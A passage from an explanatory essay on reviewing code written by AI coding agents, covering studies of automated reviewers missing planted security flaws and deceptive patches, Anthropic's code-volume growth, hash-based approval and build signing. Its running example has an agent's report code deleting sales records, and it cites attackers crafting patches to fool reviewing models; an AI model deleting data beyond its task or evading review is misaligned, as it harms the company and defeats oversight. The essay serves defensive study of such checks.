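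The clean-up function is about as short as Farrag's programs, but a reviewer can't judge it from its text alone, because its effect depends on how the company marks trial rows in a database that may not appear in the change. Automated reviewers can sometimes find problems outside the change they are reviewing. An article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes how Anthropic's review agent examined a change to encryption code and found a bug in neighbouring code that the author hadn't touched. At the sales company, the agent would need to find documentation or code that explains the marking, and neither may exist.

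Farrag also found that checks can themselves be faulty. The released verification code for one benchmark never called the benchmark's assertions, the lines that compare a program's output with the right answer. Further tests also exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the labels.

### Planted flaws and human reviewers

An attacker's code is probably harder to catch than an honest mistake, because the attacker can keep rewriting it until it looks harmless. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which a model averaged only 55.4% accuracy when judging security patches built to deceive it. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) gave GitHub's automated reviewer code samples with known security flaws. It frequently missed serious ones, such as flaws that let an outsider run commands on a database, and mostly commented on style and spelling. The product may have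 improved since, but comments about spelling could easily make a developer think someone had read the code closely.

The evidence on human reviewers is more indirect. Pereira and colleagues' 174 defects all come from changes that got into their projects, so any human review those changes received had failed to stop them, including the third that the agents found. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic looked back at failures of its chat website, claude.ai, and calculated that its automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused them, which human engineers had also missed.

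These two samples leave out every bug that a human reviewer caught, so we can't use them to estimate how often people miss bugs or whether models miss fewer. They do suggest that it's worth adding an automated reviewer to a human one. Adding a second automated reviewer may help less, because models from one company probably make many of the same mistakes. If two models each accepted 45% of wrong patches, only about 20% would get past both if their errors were independent, but more would if their errors overlapped.

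### Forty-five times as much code

A person can review code carefully only with enough time to read it. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a planned share offering. According to figures from the filing quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

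The growth was recent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. The jump from 8 to 45 may partly reflect different measures, since the 8 is for a typical engineer's merged code and the 45 is an average of all code contributed.

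An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Much of that code may be tests or routine changes that need less attention, but no plausible reduction in reading would offset a 45-fold increase. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* had already described the problem when output per engineer had only tripled in a year. Developers were stretched thin, and many proposed changes got "skims rather than deep reads". After the company introduced automated review, the share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, though these figures don't measure what share of the bugs the automated reviewer finds.

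Anthropic is an extreme case, but Shen and colleagues cite signs of the same pressure elsewhere. When 806 open-source projects took up the coding agent Cursor, their developers added 281% more lines of code during the first month, but the increase didn't last beyond two months. Another data set, covering more than 10,000 developers, shows a 91% rise in the time that teams using AI heavily spent reviewing each change.

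More code also means more missed bugs, even if reviewers stay equally good. Suppose a reviewer misses half of all bugs, and the amount of code rises 45 times with the same number of bugs per line. To keep missed bugs from increasing, the reviewer would have to miss only about one in 90. None of the results on large projects comes close to that rate.

### Making sure the reviewed code is what runs

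Even a perfect review protects the sales database only if the nightly job runs the version that the reviewer approved. The job can check this with a content hash, a short string computed from a file's bytes. With a modern hash function, nobody knows how to make two different files that have the same hash. The reviewer approves a particular hash, and the nightly job recomputes it before loading the code and refuses to run the code if the hashes don't match. Commey's broker similarly ties its approvals to objects so that nobody can swap the file after a person approves it.

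The approval has to cover everything that affects what the program does. If the report code is set to use the latest version of a spreadsheet library, the library's maintainers can change the program after the review. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and hash of every library. The approval must also cover settings, since changing "clean up: no" to "clean up: yes" may make an approved program do something quite different. Shen and colleagues similarly fixed the text of each bug report by its hash and each container by a digest (a hash of its contents), so every reviewer in their experiment worked from the same material.

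Many programs also go through a build, so the file that runs isn't the one the reviewer read. A company can have its build server start from the approved version, then use a secret key to sign the result and a record of the source and libraries it used. The production server then checks the signature before it starts the program. This check confirms who built the file and can detect later tampering, but it doesn't establish that the program is safe, and an attacker who controls the build server can sign any file.

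A developer's tool can also differ from the version that was reviewed. A Europa Press photo caption mentions a warning from Cursor in autumn 2026 that a maliciously modified version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available. Anthropic's review of the original, however careful, did not protect anyone who installed the altered copy.

Any change made after approval has to cancel that approval. GitHub can do this automatically when someone pushes new commits to a proposed change. A coding agent can answer a reviewer's comment with a new version within minutes, which brings back the burden of repeated approval, and reviewers may tire of the requests as users tire of permission prompts. Reviewers can save time by reading only what changed since the last approval, but a small edit in one file can alter what unchanged code does elsewhere.

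Matching hashes can't show whether facts outside the program have changed since the review. Suppose the clean-up function deletes rows with a customer number of zero. This is correct when the reviewer approves it, because zero marks a trial row. In the spring, the sales team starts using zero for customers who pay in cash. The code, libraries and settings still match the approved hashes, but that night the job deletes every cash sale.

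### The clean-up function under review

A careful reviewer would have had a fair chance of preventing the original accident. The function deletes data, which a sales report has no obvious reason to do, and a reviewer could question that without knowing how the company marks its trial rows. A simple automatic check could help by searching the agent's changes for database commands that delete data and sending those lines to a person. It could miss some deletions, because code can assemble a command from pieces, but the agent in this example wasn't trying to hide one.

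A review before merging would still come too late if a developer runs the report from the working folder first. Reviewers also often need to run the code themselves. Shen and colleagues let their reviewers do so in sealed containers, and the sales company's reviewers would need something similar if their cloud credentials give access to the live database.

Review can also catch harm that limits on authority don't prevent. A reviewer who compares the code with what the managers asked for may notice that it adds up the wrong column, or that it emails the right people a table containing customers' names.

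But review only reduces the chance that a harmful change gets through, and the total risk grows with the number of changes. Suppose one rewrite in a hundred contains a mistake that would delete sales records, and reviewers catch half of these mistakes. If the agent rewrites the report every month, the company has about a 6% chance of losing records within a year. If it rewrites the report every week, the chance is about 23%. If the code used a read-only database account, it could not delete the records however often the agent rewrote it.
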